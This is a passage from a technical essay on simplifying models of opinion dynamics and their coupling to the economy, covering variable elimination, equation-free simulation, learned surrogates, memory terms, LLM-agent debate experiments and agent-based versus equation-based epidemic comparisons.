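Opinions about a new product may change in weeks, but basic values can take generations to change. Prices and advertising budgets adjust within months, so in a model of basic values the economy is the variable to eliminate. Economists have long done something similar when they assume that prices clear the market for a given stock of factories, then use those prices to work out how the stock changes.

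Take the earlier model in which people copy a dominant source with probability $B$ and switch spontaneously at rate $a$. Suppose AI companies quickly adjust their advertising to the share $c$ of people who already agree with the source, so that $B$ settles at $bc$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=b\,c(1-c)+a(1-2c).$$

Agreement now reinforces itself, because each convert increases the source's reach. With $a=b=0.05$, agreement settles at 62%. The reinforcing term comes entirely from the market that the modeller has eliminated, so it does not represent conformity between people.

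The same pair of variables can call for either elimination. Alutto, Zino and colleagues (2026), in *On a Co-evolving Opinion-Leadership Model in Social Networks*, start from a continuous-time version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. They replace fixed stubbornness with a leadership variable $y_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=-(1-y_i)\,d_i-y_i\,[x_i-x_i(0)],\qquad \tau\frac{dy_i}{dt}=\alpha(1-y_i)\,x_i^2-\beta y_i\,d_i^2.$$

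Here $d_i$ is the difference between person $i$'s opinion and the weighted average opinion of the people who influence them. Strong opinions increase leadership at a rate set by $\alpha$, and disagreement with others reduces it at a rate set by $\beta$. Leaders stay closer to their initial opinions.

On online platforms, Alutto and colleagues suggest, people can gain influence quickly while their opinions stay fairly stable. This corresponds to a small $\tau$, and leadership settles at

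$$y_i^*=\frac{\alpha x_i^2}{\alpha x_i^2+\beta d_i^2}.$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=1$, someone with opinion 0.8 has a leadership of 0.91 if their contacts' opinions average 0.6, and 0.38 if they average 0. In offline communities, expressed opinions may respond to peer pressure faster than reputations change. $\tau$ is then large, and opinions settle at the Friedkin–Johnsen equilibrium for the current leadership values. Alutto and colleagues check that the fast variable is stable in both cases and give the reduced equations.

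But leadership settles slowly for people with near-neutral opinions and contacts, because its rate, $(\alpha x_i^2+\beta d_i^2)/\tau$, is close to zero for them. If $\alpha=\beta$, someone with an opinion of 0.05 whose contacts average 0 settles about a hundred times more slowly than someone with an opinion of 0.8 whose contacts average 0.6. This is consistent with one of their simulations, where an almost neutral person took much longer than the two partisans to reach a final level of leadership.

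Elimination also leaves one equation per person in this model, reducing $2n$ variables to $n$. A modeller who needs one or two cultural variables therefore still has to combine elimination with one of the closures from the earlier sections.

### Variables with similar speeds

If culture and the economy change at similar speeds, freezing either one is hard to justify, because it would change substantially while the other settled. Bosca and Ghrist (2026), in *Selective Adaptation of Beliefs and Communication on Cellular Sheaves*, measure this problem in a model where people have private opinions and separate rules for expressing them to each contact. Both the opinions and the rules adapt to reduce public disagreement. Bosca and Ghrist prove that the slow variable moves by at most

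$$\frac{\text{slow rate}\times\text{bound}\times\text{initial disagreement}}{\text{fast rate}\times\text{effective gap}}$$

while the fast one settles. The bound limits the size of the slow variable's partner: opinions if the rules are slow, and rules if opinions are slow. The effective gap measures how efficiently the fast variable removes disagreement.

Suppose the bounds, the gaps and the initial disagreement all equal 1, and the modeller will accept a movement of 0.1. The modeller can then safely treat the rules of expression as fixed if they adapt at most a tenth as fast as opinions, or treat opinions as fixed if the rules adapt at least ten times as fast as opinions. Between these limits, the result does not guarantee that either elimination is safe, but it also does not prove that both variables must change by more than 0.1.

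When expression adapts much faster than private opinions, people reach public agreement while their private opinions barely change. A cultural variable computed from social media posts could then show a fall in diversity that had not occurred in private opinions. This would matter for a political equation if people vote according to their private opinions.

Eliminating a variable can also remove an outcome altogether. A single smooth equation for one variable cannot produce repeated cycles, but two coupled equations can. Couthures, Bizyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Bifurcation analysis of an opinion dynamics model coupled with an environmental dynamics*, analyse a case in which the slow variable opposes opinion instead of reinforcing it. Let $p$ be the opinion that everyone shares, with positive values favouring environmentally harmful behaviour, and let $e$ be damage relative to a tolerable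 level. With the functions in their example,

$$\tau_x\frac{dp}{dt}=-p+(1-\beta)\tanh(3p)-\beta\tanh(3e),\qquad \tau_e\frac{de}{dt}=p-\gamma e.$$

People give weight $\beta$ to the state of the environment and $1-\beta$ to one another. The environment recovers at rate $\gamma$.

Cycles can begin around the neutral state when

$$3(1-\beta)>1+\gamma\,\frac{\tau_x}{\tau_e},$$

provided that the environment's opposing effect is strong enough to prevent opinion from simply running away to one side. The left-hand side plays the role of $J$, so conformity has to be strong enough for opinion to reinforce itself. The required margin above 1 shrinks as the environment becomes slower. In the other direction, with $\gamma=0.2$, cycles can't start from the neutral state if the environment is more than about eight times as fast as opinion.

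For equal speeds and $\gamma=0.2$, Couthures and colleagues find five steady states at $\beta=0.24$. At $\beta=0.25$, only the neutral one remains, and it is unstable, so the system cycles. Harmful behaviour damages the environment until the damage reverses opinion, which reverses again after the environment recovers. The cycles shrink as $\beta$ rises and end near $\beta=0.60$, above which the neutral state is stable. A reduced model that assumed the environment adjusted instantly would have no cycles at any $\beta$.

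This qualifies the earlier result that a political backlash always stabilises the two-equation model of human influence, in which cultural and political losses each faded on their own. If conformity is strong enough for a cultural loss to reinforce itself, a backlash may instead produce alternating periods of dependence on AI and resistance to it. However, the analysis by Couthures and colleagues assumes that everyone already agrees. They prove that a unanimous population stays unanimous in their model, but not that a divided one always becomes unanimous, so the cycles could look different in a society with lasting divisions of opinion.

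## Building reduced models from simulation data

Some opinion models have rules that nobody can reduce to an equation by hand. For instance, people may respond to news at random times, or a language model may determine how they react to one another. A modeller can still simulate such a model and compute any aggregate from the results. The simulation can then replace the missing equation or supply data for fitting one.

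### The equation-free method

The equation-free method uses short simulations to find out what an equation for the aggregates would predict. Tsoumanis, Siettos and colleagues (2009), in *Equation-Free Multiscale Computations in Social Networks*, apply it to a model of moods spreading between people. One step of the method works as follows:

1. Choose the aggregates and give them starting values, such as an average opinion of 0.1.
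2. Create many detailed populations that match these values, which researchers call lifting.
3. Simulate each population for a short time $T$.
4. Compute the aggregates again and average them over all the populations.

Together, these steps define a function $\Phi_T$ that turns the present aggregates $u$ into their values a time $T$ later:

$$u(t+T)=\Phi_T(u(t)).$$

Nobody has to write $\Phi_T$ down, because a batch of simulations gives its value wherever the modeller needs it.

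One use is to save time by extrapolating. If average opinion rises by 0.01 over a simulated week, the modeller can assume the same rate for another four weeks, create new populations with the resulting average opinion and simulate one more week. The modeller then needs to simulate only a fifth of the period.

The method is more valuable for finding steady states, where $u=\Phi_T(u)$. Suppose that populations that start at an average opinion of 0.10 end at 0.11, and those that start at 0.20 end at 0.23. The changes are 0.01 and 0.03, and a straight line through them reaches zero at 0.05. The modeller runs new simulations near 0.05 to improve the estimate, and repeats this until the change vanishes. The slope of $\Phi_T$ also shows whether the steady state is stable. The slope here is 1.2, so small deviations grow by 20% in each short run. The steady state is therefore unstable, and an ordinary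 simulation would not find it because it would move away from it.

Unstable states matter because they mark the boundary between outcomes and meet stable ones at folds. To find a fold, the modeller follows the steady states while slowly changing a parameter. There is no nearby steady state beyond the fold, so the modeller treats the parameter as another unknown and solves for the next point a fixed distance along the curve. The modeller can then follow the curve around the fold and onto the unstable branch.

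Random variation makes these calculations difficult. If two starting values differ by 0.01 and each measured end value has an error of 0.001, the slope has an error of about 0.14, which can be enough to mistake a stable state for an unstable one. In *Noise Reduction in Coarse Bifurcation Analysis of Stochastic Agent-Based Models*, Avitabile, Hoyle and Samaey (2014) note that this noise can stop the search from converging. They developed a weighted form of lifting that removes the noise, and applied it to a model of customers who choose between two products according to their own preferences and other people's purchases. With this method, they showed that a market split between two factions, each loyal to its own product, becomes unstable at a tipping point.

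### A network with five steady states

Tsoumanis and colleagues model 20,000 people whose moods about some shared concern, such as a local election, range from −1 to 1. Good and bad news push each person's mood up or down, and without news it returns to zero. People also compare themselves with their contacts, and each meeting moves a person's mood toward the contact's. People with more contacts have more meetings.

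Tsoumanis and colleagues sorted people by number of contacts, divided them into 80 equal groups and used each group's average mood as an aggregate. They averaged 1,920 simulated populations for each evaluation of $\Phi_T$. The parameter they varied controls how many contacts people have.

Long simulations had a single stable average mood on networks with about 11 contacts per person, and up to three on denser networks. The equation-free calculation also revealed the unstable states between them, so five steady states can exist on the same kind of network. It also revealed three tipping points. At one of them, the middle stable state disappears as the network becomes denser. Ordinary simulations had shown only that this happens between about 25 and 31 contacts per person, while the equation-free calculation showed that it happens close to 31.

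### Missing aggregates

The method assumes that everything outside the aggregates soon settles to values that depend on them. Tsoumanis and colleagues tested this by starting some populations with everyone in the same mood. The spread of moods changed quickly at first, then depended only on the average mood, following a single curve. This curve is a slow manifold, like the one in the previous section, but found by simulation instead of algebra.

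The assumption fails when a population has lasting divisions that the aggregates do not record. In the earlier conformity model with $J=1.5$ and no outside pressure, two equal camps that ignore each other can settle at opinions of 0.86 and −0.86. The average opinion is then 0, and it is stable because a small shift within either camp dies away at a rate of about 0.6. A modeller who tracks only the average might create matching populations by giving everyone an opinion near 0. In those populations a small shift grows at a rate of 0.5, so the method would classify a stable society as unstable. Running the simulations for longer would not help if both camps always start from the same opinion.

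A practical check for missing variables is to create populations in several different ways that all give the same aggregates. If the aggregates still follow different paths after a short initial period, the reduced model is missing at least one important variable.

### Learned surrogates for a market and an epidemic

A surrogate is an equation that a modeller fits to simulation output and then uses instead of the simulation. *Tasks Makyth Models* (Fabiani, Evangelou and colleagues, 2023) builds several for a model of 50,000 financial traders. Each trader's inclination to buy or sell is a number between −1 and 1, which good news raises and bad news lowers. A trader buys when the number reaches 1 and sells when it reaches −1, after which it returns to 0. Traders also react to how many others are buying and selling, and the parameter $g$ measures the strength of this imitation. In simulations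 with $g$ above about 45.5, buying prompts more buying until everyone rushes to buy.

One kind of surrogate describes the whole distribution of traders' inclinations, as a Fokker–Planck equation does. A neural network learns how fast the density changes at each point. Fabiani and colleagues chose the network's inputs with a regression method that gives each candidate a relevance weight. They left out the third derivative of the density because its weight was 0.04, while every other candidate had a weight of at least 0.12.

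Another kind has a single variable $x$. To find it, they summarised each simulated population by 37 percentiles of the distribution, together with the buying and selling rates. They then applied diffusion maps, a technique that looks for a few coordinates that preserve which states are similar. One coordinate was enough, and each of its values corresponded to exactly one average inclination, so the plain average would have served equally well. Two neural networks then learned the functions $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in

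$$dx=\mu(x;g)\,dt+\sigma(x;g)\,dW,$$

where $\mu$ is the predictable drift and $\sigma$ the size of the random fluctuations $dW$.

| Method | Tipping point in $g$ |
|---|---|
| Equation derived by hand for infinitely many traders | 41.90 |
| Equation-free calculation | 45.60 |
| Learned equation for the distribution, two versions | 45.34 and 45.77 |
| Learned equation for one variable | 45.77 |

The equation derived by hand puts the tipping point about 8% too low, while the others are all within 1% of the simulated value. But a model that locates the tipping point accurately can still get the timing wrong. At $g=45.25$, just below the tipping point, random fluctuations eventually set off a bubble, after an average of 434 time units in the full simulation but only 84 in the one-variable surrogate. Fabiani and colleagues explain that such waiting times depend exponentially on the distance to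 the tipping point, so a small error in its location has a large effect.

Simulating 10,000 of these bubbles took 34 minutes with the surrogate and 18.6 days of computing time with the full model, about 800 times as long. This comparison leaves out the work of generating the training data. The one-variable surrogate required 550 simulations near a tipping point whose approximate location Fabiani and colleagues already knew. The equation for the distribution needed far more data, about 15 million points, of which they used a million for training. Even then, one of its two versions traced the unstable branch poorly.

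The published version of this work, *Task-oriented machine learning surrogates for tipping points of agent-based models* (Fabiani, Evangelou and colleagues, 2024), adds an epidemic on a random network, and a single variable is again enough near the tipping point. Theory predicts this for folds, because one combination of variables changes very slowly near a fold while the others still settle quickly.

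This is encouraging for a coupled model with one cultural variable, but only close to a fold. The trader model is also a favourable case, since all traders respond to the same buying and selling rates and don't form separate camps. For opinion models that form clusters, *Hierarchical Clustering and Dimensional Reduction for Optimal Control of Large-Scale Agent-Based Models* (Monti, Diele and Kalise, 2025) groups people who behave alike and tracks the centre of each group.

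### How discarded detail becomes memory

The earlier example of three people in a line showed that an aggregate can acquire memory when a modeller discards detail. A small linear example gives the exact form of this memory. Let $c$ be the average opinion of social media users and $y$ that of everyone else, with zero as the neutral opinion. Each month,

$$c(t+1)=a\,c(t)+b\,y(t),\qquad y(t+1)=d\,c(t)+e\,y(t).$$

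A modeller who observes only $c$ can remove $y$ by substituting the second equation into the first over and over:

$$c(t+1)=a\,c(t)+bd\,\big[c(t-1)+e\,c(t-2)+e^2c(t-3)+\dots\big]+b\,e^t\,y(0).$$

The sum in brackets goes back to $c(0)$. The first term depends on the present, the bracket on the past, and the last term on a starting value that the modeller never observed. If $e$ is between 0 and 1, older months have less influence.

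The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, which comes from statistical physics, shows that the same three parts appear when a modeller keeps only some aggregates of a much larger system, even a nonlinear one. Wulkow, Koltai and Schütte (2022), in *Memory-based reduced modelling and data-based estimation of opinion spreading*, use it to predict the shares of a population that hold each opinion. They cut off the memory after $p$ time steps and treat the unobserved remainder as random noise $\xi$ with a mean of zero:

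$$x_{t+1}=\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}H_k\,\varphi(x_{t-k})+\xi_{t+1}.$$

Here $x_t$ contains the opinion shares, $\varphi$ is a list of simple functions such as the shares and their squares, and the matrices $H_k$ contain coefficients estimated from simulations. The formalism suggests that each memory term involves only one past time. Five functions and ten time steps then give 50 candidate terms, whereas allowing every combination across the ten steps would give almost ten million. A penalty on the coefficients removes most of the 50.

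### The gain from memory on three networks

Wulkow and colleagues tested this on 5,000 simulated people with three possible opinions. At each step, everyone picks a random neighbour and may adopt that neighbour's opinion. The probability is 0.165 for changes from opinion 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, but only 0.03 in the opposite directions, so each opinion becomes popular in turn. For each network, Wulkow and colleagues fitted equations to 12 simulations and tested the equations' forecasts on eight others.

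| Network | Effect of memory on forecasts |
|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | No improvement |
| Two clusters of 2,500 people | Large improvement from one past step, with further gains up to about ten steps |
| Five clusters of 1,000 people | Clear improvement, with small further gains up to nearly 20 steps |

In the clustered networks, all members of a cluster are linked to each other, but two people from different clusters are linked with probability 0.0001. As in the earlier population of two communities, total shares do not determine how opinions are divided between clusters, but past totals help rule out some divisions. On the complete network, the present shares determine the expected change exactly, and the fitted coefficients were very close to the true ones.

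For two clusters and a memory of one past step, the fitted equation for the share of opinion 1 was

$$x_{t+1}=1.9691\,x_t-0.9700\,x_{t-1}.$$

The equation mostly continues the latest trend. It predicts 0.419 if the share has just risen from 0.40 to 0.41, and 0.400 if the share has just fallen from 0.42 to 0.41. A model without memory must give the same forecast in both cases.

The equation works for short forecasts, and Wulkow and colleagues used it for 20 steps at a time. It is unsuitable for a coupled model that runs for decades, because when started from a constant share it gives a negative share after about 80 steps. A modeller would at least have to constrain the shares to between 0 and 1 and test the long-run behaviour separately from the short-run forecasts.

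### Memory in a coupled model without delays

The general coupled form, $dc/dt=f(c,E,P)$, depends only on current values. Using it means assuming that the discarded details either do not matter or settle much faster than culture, the economy and the state.

Dropping the memory terms can give wrong predictions, as the example with social media users shows. Let $a=0.8$, $b=d=0.1$ and $e=0.9$. Without memory, a deviation in users' opinions halves in about three months. In the full model it eventually halves only every 18 months, because everyone else's opinions change slowly and keep influencing users toward the old opinion. Suppose AI companies respond to support by advertising more, which adds $g\,c(t)$ to users' opinions each month. Opinion then grows without limit once $g$ exceeds 0.2 in the model without memory, but the threshold in the full model is only 0.1.

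The modeller can correct the tipping point without adding delays. Near the tipping point, $c$ changes so slowly that all recent values are almost equal, and the memory terms add up to $bd/(1-e)=0.1$ times the present value. Adding this to $a$ gives a coefficient of 0.9 and the correct tipping point. This is adiabatic elimination again, and as in the model with ageing, it gets the speed wrong. Without the advertising feedback, deviations in the corrected model halve in under seven months, when they should take 18. Tracking $y$ as a second cultural variable would get both the tipping point and the speed right.

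Coupling also creates memory of the other domains. If the opinions of people outside social media respond to the economy, past values of $E$ enter the equation for $c$. A cultural module fitted with the economy held constant would lack these terms, however many past values of $c$ it included.

### Opinion dynamics among AI agents

Fitted equations suit populations of language models because nobody can write down the rule by which a language model changes its opinion. Researchers can also use these populations to test whether a reduced model for one kind of agent works for another.

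In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) simulated debates on whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. They placed 100 agents on five networks with different levels of homophily and ran each set-up ten times with Llama 3.2 3B as the agents and ten times with Gemma 3 4B. In each of 100 rounds, every agent debated a random neighbour and could then move its opinion one point up or down a seven-point scale.

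When half the agents started at "strongly agree" and half at "strongly disagree", Llama populations moved towards agreement on every network except the fully segregated one. On the least segregated networks, most of the shift happened within 20 rounds. Gemma populations barely moved on any of the five networks. A surrogate trained on the Llama debates would therefore fail badly for Gemma, even with the same network and initial opinions.

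The debate procedure also affected the outcome. When Cau and colleagues told agents how opinions were distributed among their neighbours, Gemma populations also shifted towards agreement if opponents were often linked. Both models are small and the debates covered only one question, so the results provide little evidence about how today's leading models would behave. However, they contradict the assumption that different models will act alike if given the same prompts, an assumption that *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) also questions.

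He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted two standard opinion models to such conversations in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*. They had groups of five agents discuss a fictional person named Noah for 20 rounds and scored the sentiment of each message. They then fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model and the DeGroot model, which is the same model without stubbornness. For DeGroot, the sum of residuals, which measures the remaining error, ranged from 0.0087 for DeepSeek V3 to 1.10 for Mistral Large. For Friedkin–Johnsen, where the agents' prompts also included their initial opinions, it ranged from 0.11 to 1.65, with the same two LLMs at the extremes.

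These fits are weaker evidence than the smallest residuals suggest. The DeGroot model has 20 free weights for five agents, and each discussion supplies only 95 new opinion values to fit. He and colleagues also calculated the residuals on the same discussions they used to estimate the weights, so the residuals do not measure how well the models would predict a new discussion.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested their equations on separate simulations. Their agents, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, exchanged posts on contested topics over several kinds of random network. The most informative model adds a pull towards a fixed opinion $b$ to the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. Including $b$ reduced the cumulative error in average opinion by up to 88%, probably because it lets the model account for a common drift. If all agents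 have the same total influence, averaging and stubbornness alone leave the population's average exactly where it began.

The resulting equation has the same form as the earlier one for AI editing, with $b$ in place of the AI's position $\nu$, but the pull now comes from the agents themselves. Probine and colleagues found that $b$ depends on both the language model and the topic. If AI agents took part in public debate, a coupled model might therefore need a new value of $b$ whenever companies replaced one language model with another.

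An accurate equation for average opinion can still miss a change in diversity. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) points out that shifts in aggregate opinion do not fully describe a population that is also becoming more homogeneous. It also advises caution in using LLM populations as stand-ins for humans, so coefficients fitted to AI agents would need separate evidence before they could represent people in a cultural module.

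## Agent-based and differential-equation models of diffusion compared

Most of the approximations so far were tested separately, often on models that suited them. Epidemiology offers a more systematic comparison, which grew partly out of a policy dispute. In the early 2000s, an equation-based model of a smallpox attack supported vaccinating everyone, while three agent-based models supported vaccinating the contacts of known cases or a mixture of the two policies. But the simulated populations ranged from 800 to 10 million, and many other assumptions differed too. The equation-based model closely reproduced the results of one of the agent-based models when run with that model's parameters, so the type of model probably did not cause that disagreement.

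In *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, Rahmandad and Sterman (2007) gave agent-based and differential-equation models the same parameters, so any difference in the results has to come from the network, differences between people or chance.

### The contagion model

People are susceptible, exposed, infected or removed. Exposed people have no symptoms yet but can already pass the disease on, and removed people have recovered or died. With $S$, $E$, $I$ and $R$ for the numbers in each state ($E$ is not the economic variable here), $N$ for the population and time in days, the differential equations are

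$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-f,\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=f-\frac{E}{15},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{E-I}{15},\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{I}{15},$$

$$f=(0.2\,E+0.075\,I)\,\frac SN.$$

An exposed person meets four people a day and infects each susceptible one with probability 0.05, which gives a transmission rate of 0.2 a day. An infected person meets 1.25 people a day and infects each susceptible one with probability 0.06, which gives 0.075. Each stage lasts 15 days on average, so one case in a fully susceptible population causes an average of $15\times(0.2+0.075)=4.125$ others. This is the basic reproduction number, $R_0$. The factor $S/N$ is the mean-field approximation.

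The agent-based version tracks 200 people, two of whom start out exposed. Rahmandad and Sterman placed them on five kinds of network. One is fully connected, and the other four have about ten links per person:

- a random network
- a scale-free network, where a few people have very many links
- a ring lattice, where people meet only their five nearest neighbours on each side
- a small-world network, which is a ring lattice with 5% of its links redirected to random people

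On each network, they simulated one population in which everyone had the same expected number of contacts per day, and another in which some people were more sociable than others and those with more links had more contacts. They ran each of the ten resulting populations 1,000 times.

### Results on five networks

The table shows the averages over these runs. The first number in each cell is for equal contact rates and the second for unequal ones. An asterisk means that the differential equation's prediction lies outside the range that contains 95% of the runs.

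| Model | Day of the peak | Infected at the peak | Infected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential equation | 48 | 27.1% | 98% |
| Fully connected | 50 / 45 | 29.1% / 27.1% | 97% / 90%* |
| Random | 53 / 50 | 26.5% / 25.1% | 92%* / 86%* |
| Scale-free | 61 / 44 | 24.6% / 23.9% | 92%* / 80%* |
| Small-world | 87 / 84 | 18.1%* / 16.5%* | 92% / 83%* |
| Ring lattice | 84 / 75 | 9.3%* / 8.5%* | 65% / 51%* |

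The equation's peak day is inside the range for all ten populations, its peak size for six and its total for only three.

Clustering slows the epidemic and flattens its peak. On a ring lattice, an infected person's contacts mostly know one another, so the group soon runs out of susceptible people to infect, even if most of the population is still healthy. Unequal contact rates bring the peak forward by 3 to 17 days, because sociable people catch the disease early and spread it quickly. But these people also recover early, which leaves a less sociable population and reduces the total share infected by 6 to 14 percentage points.

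In 2% to 7% of runs, depending on the population, the disease died out before reaching a tenth of the people. The differential equation can't reproduce this because it always produces an epidemic when $R_0$ is above 1.

Rahmandad and Sterman compare the differential equation with the range of agent-based runs because a health official has to prepare for one epidemic, which may be far from the average. On the scale-free network with unequal contact rates, 95% of runs peaked between days 4 and 75, so a four-day error in the average hardly matters. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Rahmandad (2004) called the differences statistically insignificant. The later version makes the better argument that the differences are statistically significant but many are too small to matter in practice.

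However, a wide range makes this test easy to pass. On the small-world network with equal contact rates, the equation puts the peak 39 days too early on average, yet it passes because individual runs peaked anywhere between days 22 and 154. Chance matters less in larger populations, but the effect of the network remains. Rahmandad and Sterman report in their supplement that, on this network, the standard deviation of the peak size falls from 7.9 percentage points with 50 people to 3.4 with 800. The equation's error rises from 5.5 points to 8.2 over the same increase in population. For a cultural variable that represents millions of people, the error in the average is probably the more relevant measure.

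The equation's error also depends on how contagious the disease is. With half the contacts, the equation predicts that 81% of people catch the disease, but on the small-world network an average of only 25% do. With twice the contacts, both figures are close to 100%. Network structure therefore matters most for things that spread weakly.

### Biased parameters from a good fit

Epidemiologists often have to estimate parameters from case counts. To imitate this, Rahmandad and Sterman treated individual simulation runs as if real epidemics had produced them. They fitted the differential equation to 200 runs from each population by adjusting the two infection probabilities and the average length of the exposed stage.

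The fits were excellent, with a median $R^2$ of at least 0.985 in every population (1 is a perfect match). But the fitted parameters were wrong in every population except the fully connected one with equal contact rates. On the ring lattice with equal rates, the median estimate of $R_0$ was 1.61 instead of 4.125. On the scale-free network with unequal rates, the estimated exposed stage lasted 3.6 days instead of 15.

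In this kind of equation, the share of people $F$ who eventually catch the disease fixes the reproduction number:

$$R_0=-\frac{\ln(1-F)}{F}.$$

If clustering stops an epidemic at 65% of the population, the formula gives a reproduction number of 1.61. The equation produces an epidemic that small only when the reproduction number is that low, so the fit compensates for the missing network by lowering the infection probabilities or shortening the exposed stage. It then adjusts the same parameters to match the epidemic's timing.

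### Predicting an intervention

A biased parameter doesn't matter if the modeller only wants to describe the curve. To test whether the fitted equations could also predict the effect of a policy, Rahmandad and Sterman added restrictions that gradually reduce contacts as confirmed cases rise from two to ten, eventually to 15% of normal. The table gives the results for unequal contact rates. With the true parameters, the equations predict that 19.0% of people catch the disease on any of these networks.

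| Network | Median fitted $R_0$ | Infected in total, simulation | Infected in total, fitted equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2.96 | 24.9% | 10.5% |
| Random | 2.54 | 20.1% | 7.5% |
| Scale-free | 2.27 | 24.7% | 6.1% |
| Small-world | 2.54 | 11.7% | 8.3% |
| Ring lattice | 1.35 | 9.9% | 4.7% |

The fitted equation overestimates the effect of the restrictions on every network, and on the scale-free one it predicts only a quarter of the cases. With contacts at 15% of normal, its reproduction number on that network is about 0.34, compared with 0.62 for the true parameters. In the simulation, sociable people also infect many others before the restrictions take hold. In all ten populations, the fitted equation predicts the size of the peak less accurately than the equation with the true individual parameters.

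Opinion models can have the same problem. In the earlier model, people copy a dominant source with probability $B$ and switch spontaneously at rate $a=0.05$. Suppose half the population copies the source with probability 0.4, the other half never hears it, and the halves do not influence each other. Agreement with the source settles at 90% in one half and 50% in the other, or 70% overall. A modeller who knows $a$ and fits a single equation to the 70% gets $B=0.067$, a third of the true average of 0.2. If a regulator then halves the source's reach, the fitted equation predicts that agreement falls to 62.5%, a drop more than twice as large as the actual fall to 66.7%.

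Later work confirms that a model can fit well and still forecast badly, but the error can also be in the opposite direction. In *Predicting the Effectiveness of Endemic Infectious Disease Control Interventions*, Malloy, Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues (2021) calibrated four models of a lifelong infection to the same 10% prevalence, then reduced transmission. Where the disease survived, long-run prevalence was at least 40% higher in the well-mixed models than in the network models, so the well-mixed models underestimated the intervention's effect. The two types produced similar results for interventions that were highly effective and reached most people. *A social network model of COVID-19* also finds that testing, quarantine and contact tracing tend to work better on a network than under uniform mixing. Because the direction of the error varies, a modeller can't apply one standard correction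 to a fitted equation.

### Detail, breadth and cost

The differential equation has four variables regardless of population size, while the agent-based model has four per person, and its computing time can grow with the square of the population. The agent-based model is also harder to understand, and slow runs leave less time to test other assumptions. Equations, however, are rigid. *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) notes that a modeller can extend an agent-based model in almost limitless ways.

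Rahmandad and Sterman think that individual detail often competes with breadth, the number of feedbacks a model includes. Their restrictions on contacts could equally represent frightened people staying at home. In the equation, this one feedback cuts the total infected from 98% to 19%, a larger change than any of the networks produced. Uncertain parameters can also matter as much as the network. Estimates of $R_0$ for smallpox range from 3 to 6, and the equation's peak moves from day 64 to day 36 across that range.

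They advise simulating individuals when the network's structure is known from data, affects the result and stays stable over the period of interest. Policies that target particular people or links generally need such a model as well. Otherwise, a modeller may do better with a broad, simple model and many tests of its assumptions. An intermediate option is to divide the equation's population into more groups. They warn against basing a decision on a single run of any model.

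COVID-19 forecasting gives some support for breadth. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) compared models used to project US deaths and found that those that included how people react to the pandemic tended to be more accurate over the long term. This is only a correlation, and the teams that modelled behaviour may have been better in other ways.

Network models do not always need more computation than well-mixed ones. *Connecting Mass-action Models and Network Models for Infectious Diseases* (Le and Onnela, 2024) relates the two types mathematically. In the published version, Le and Onnela analysed simulated epidemics on a real contact network of 673 students, and the network model fitted better and needed less computation than the well-mixed one. They had generated the epidemics on that same network, so the result shows the benefit of knowing the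 network, which modellers usually do not.

For these reasons, it seems better for a model of disempowerment to include culture, the economy and the state in simple form before adding detail to any one of them. It also seems unwise to estimate the strength of an AI source by fitting a model to average opinion and then use that estimate to predict the effect of regulation.

### From infections to opinions

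Rahmandad and Sterman suggest that their results may apply to rumours, innovations and financial panics, but they did not test this. Some of their mechanisms clearly depend on features of the disease. For example, unequal contact rates reduced the total number of infections because people with many contacts recovered and stopped infecting others, but such people can go on spreading an opinion for years after adopting it.

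Opinions are also reversible, and calibration may work less well for reversible processes. In *Comparability of Results from Pair and Classical Model Formulations*, Ong, Fu and colleagues (2012) compared a standard model of sexually transmitted infections with one that tracks how long partnerships last. They calibrated the standard model to the partnership model's prevalence, then compared how much condom use each required to stop transmission. For HIV, which people keep for life, the answers were mostly close. For gonorrhoea, which people can catch again, the standard model sometimes required nearly 100% condom use when the partnership model required almost none. One reason is that the standard model ignores reinfection between partners. Friends can likewise win each other back to an opinion. However, irreversibility does not guarantee a good forecast, since the infection that Malloy and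 colleagues modelled was lifelong.

People may also need to hear an opinion from several contacts before they adopt it, as in the q-voter model. Clustering could then help the opinion spread, because it makes a person's contacts more likely to agree. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, simulated behaviours that people become more likely to adopt once they have met enough adopters. Even under the most favourable conditions, clustered networks beat random ones by 5% in only 22% of the parameter combinations. Sassine and Rahmandad (2024), in *How Does Network Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?*, conclude that clustering helps mainly when repetition matters and people lose interest quickly. So the finding that clustering slows diffusion often holds for these opinions too, but a modeller can't assume that it will.

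The epidemic comparison also doesn't cover cases in which either of two opinions can win a lasting majority. Edwards, Huet and colleagues modelled such a case in *Comparing an individual-based model of behaviour diffusion* (2003), with 100 people who choose between behaviours A and B. Each of a person's contacts who chooses A adds 3 points to A's appeal, and each who chooses B adds 2 points to B's. A parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably people pick the more appealing option.

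At $\beta=0.15$, choices are fairly random, and both the simulation and its mean-field equation settle with about 68% choosing A. Above roughly $\beta=0.52$, the equation has two stable states, one near 0% and one near 100%. At $\beta=0.6$ and with 23% initially choosing A, both models end near 100%, though the equation gets there sooner. With 15% initially choosing A, the share in the equation falls to 0%, while the average of 150 simulations still rises towards 100%.

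Edwards and colleagues suggest that random choices let the simulated population escape the state in which everybody chooses B. They did not separate the effect of random choices from that of unequal numbers of contacts, which the equation also leaves out. Their full model includes counter-influence, in which people react against contacts they disagree with, but they switched this off for the comparison, so the comparison does not show how well an equation handles it.

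## Fluctuations, minority clusters and rare transitions

The mean-field equation of Edwards and colleagues cannot produce the escape they attribute to random choices, because such equations describe an infinitely large population, in which individual random choices average out. In a finite population, these choices can decide which opinion wins and how long it stays in the majority.

### The noisy voter model in a finite population

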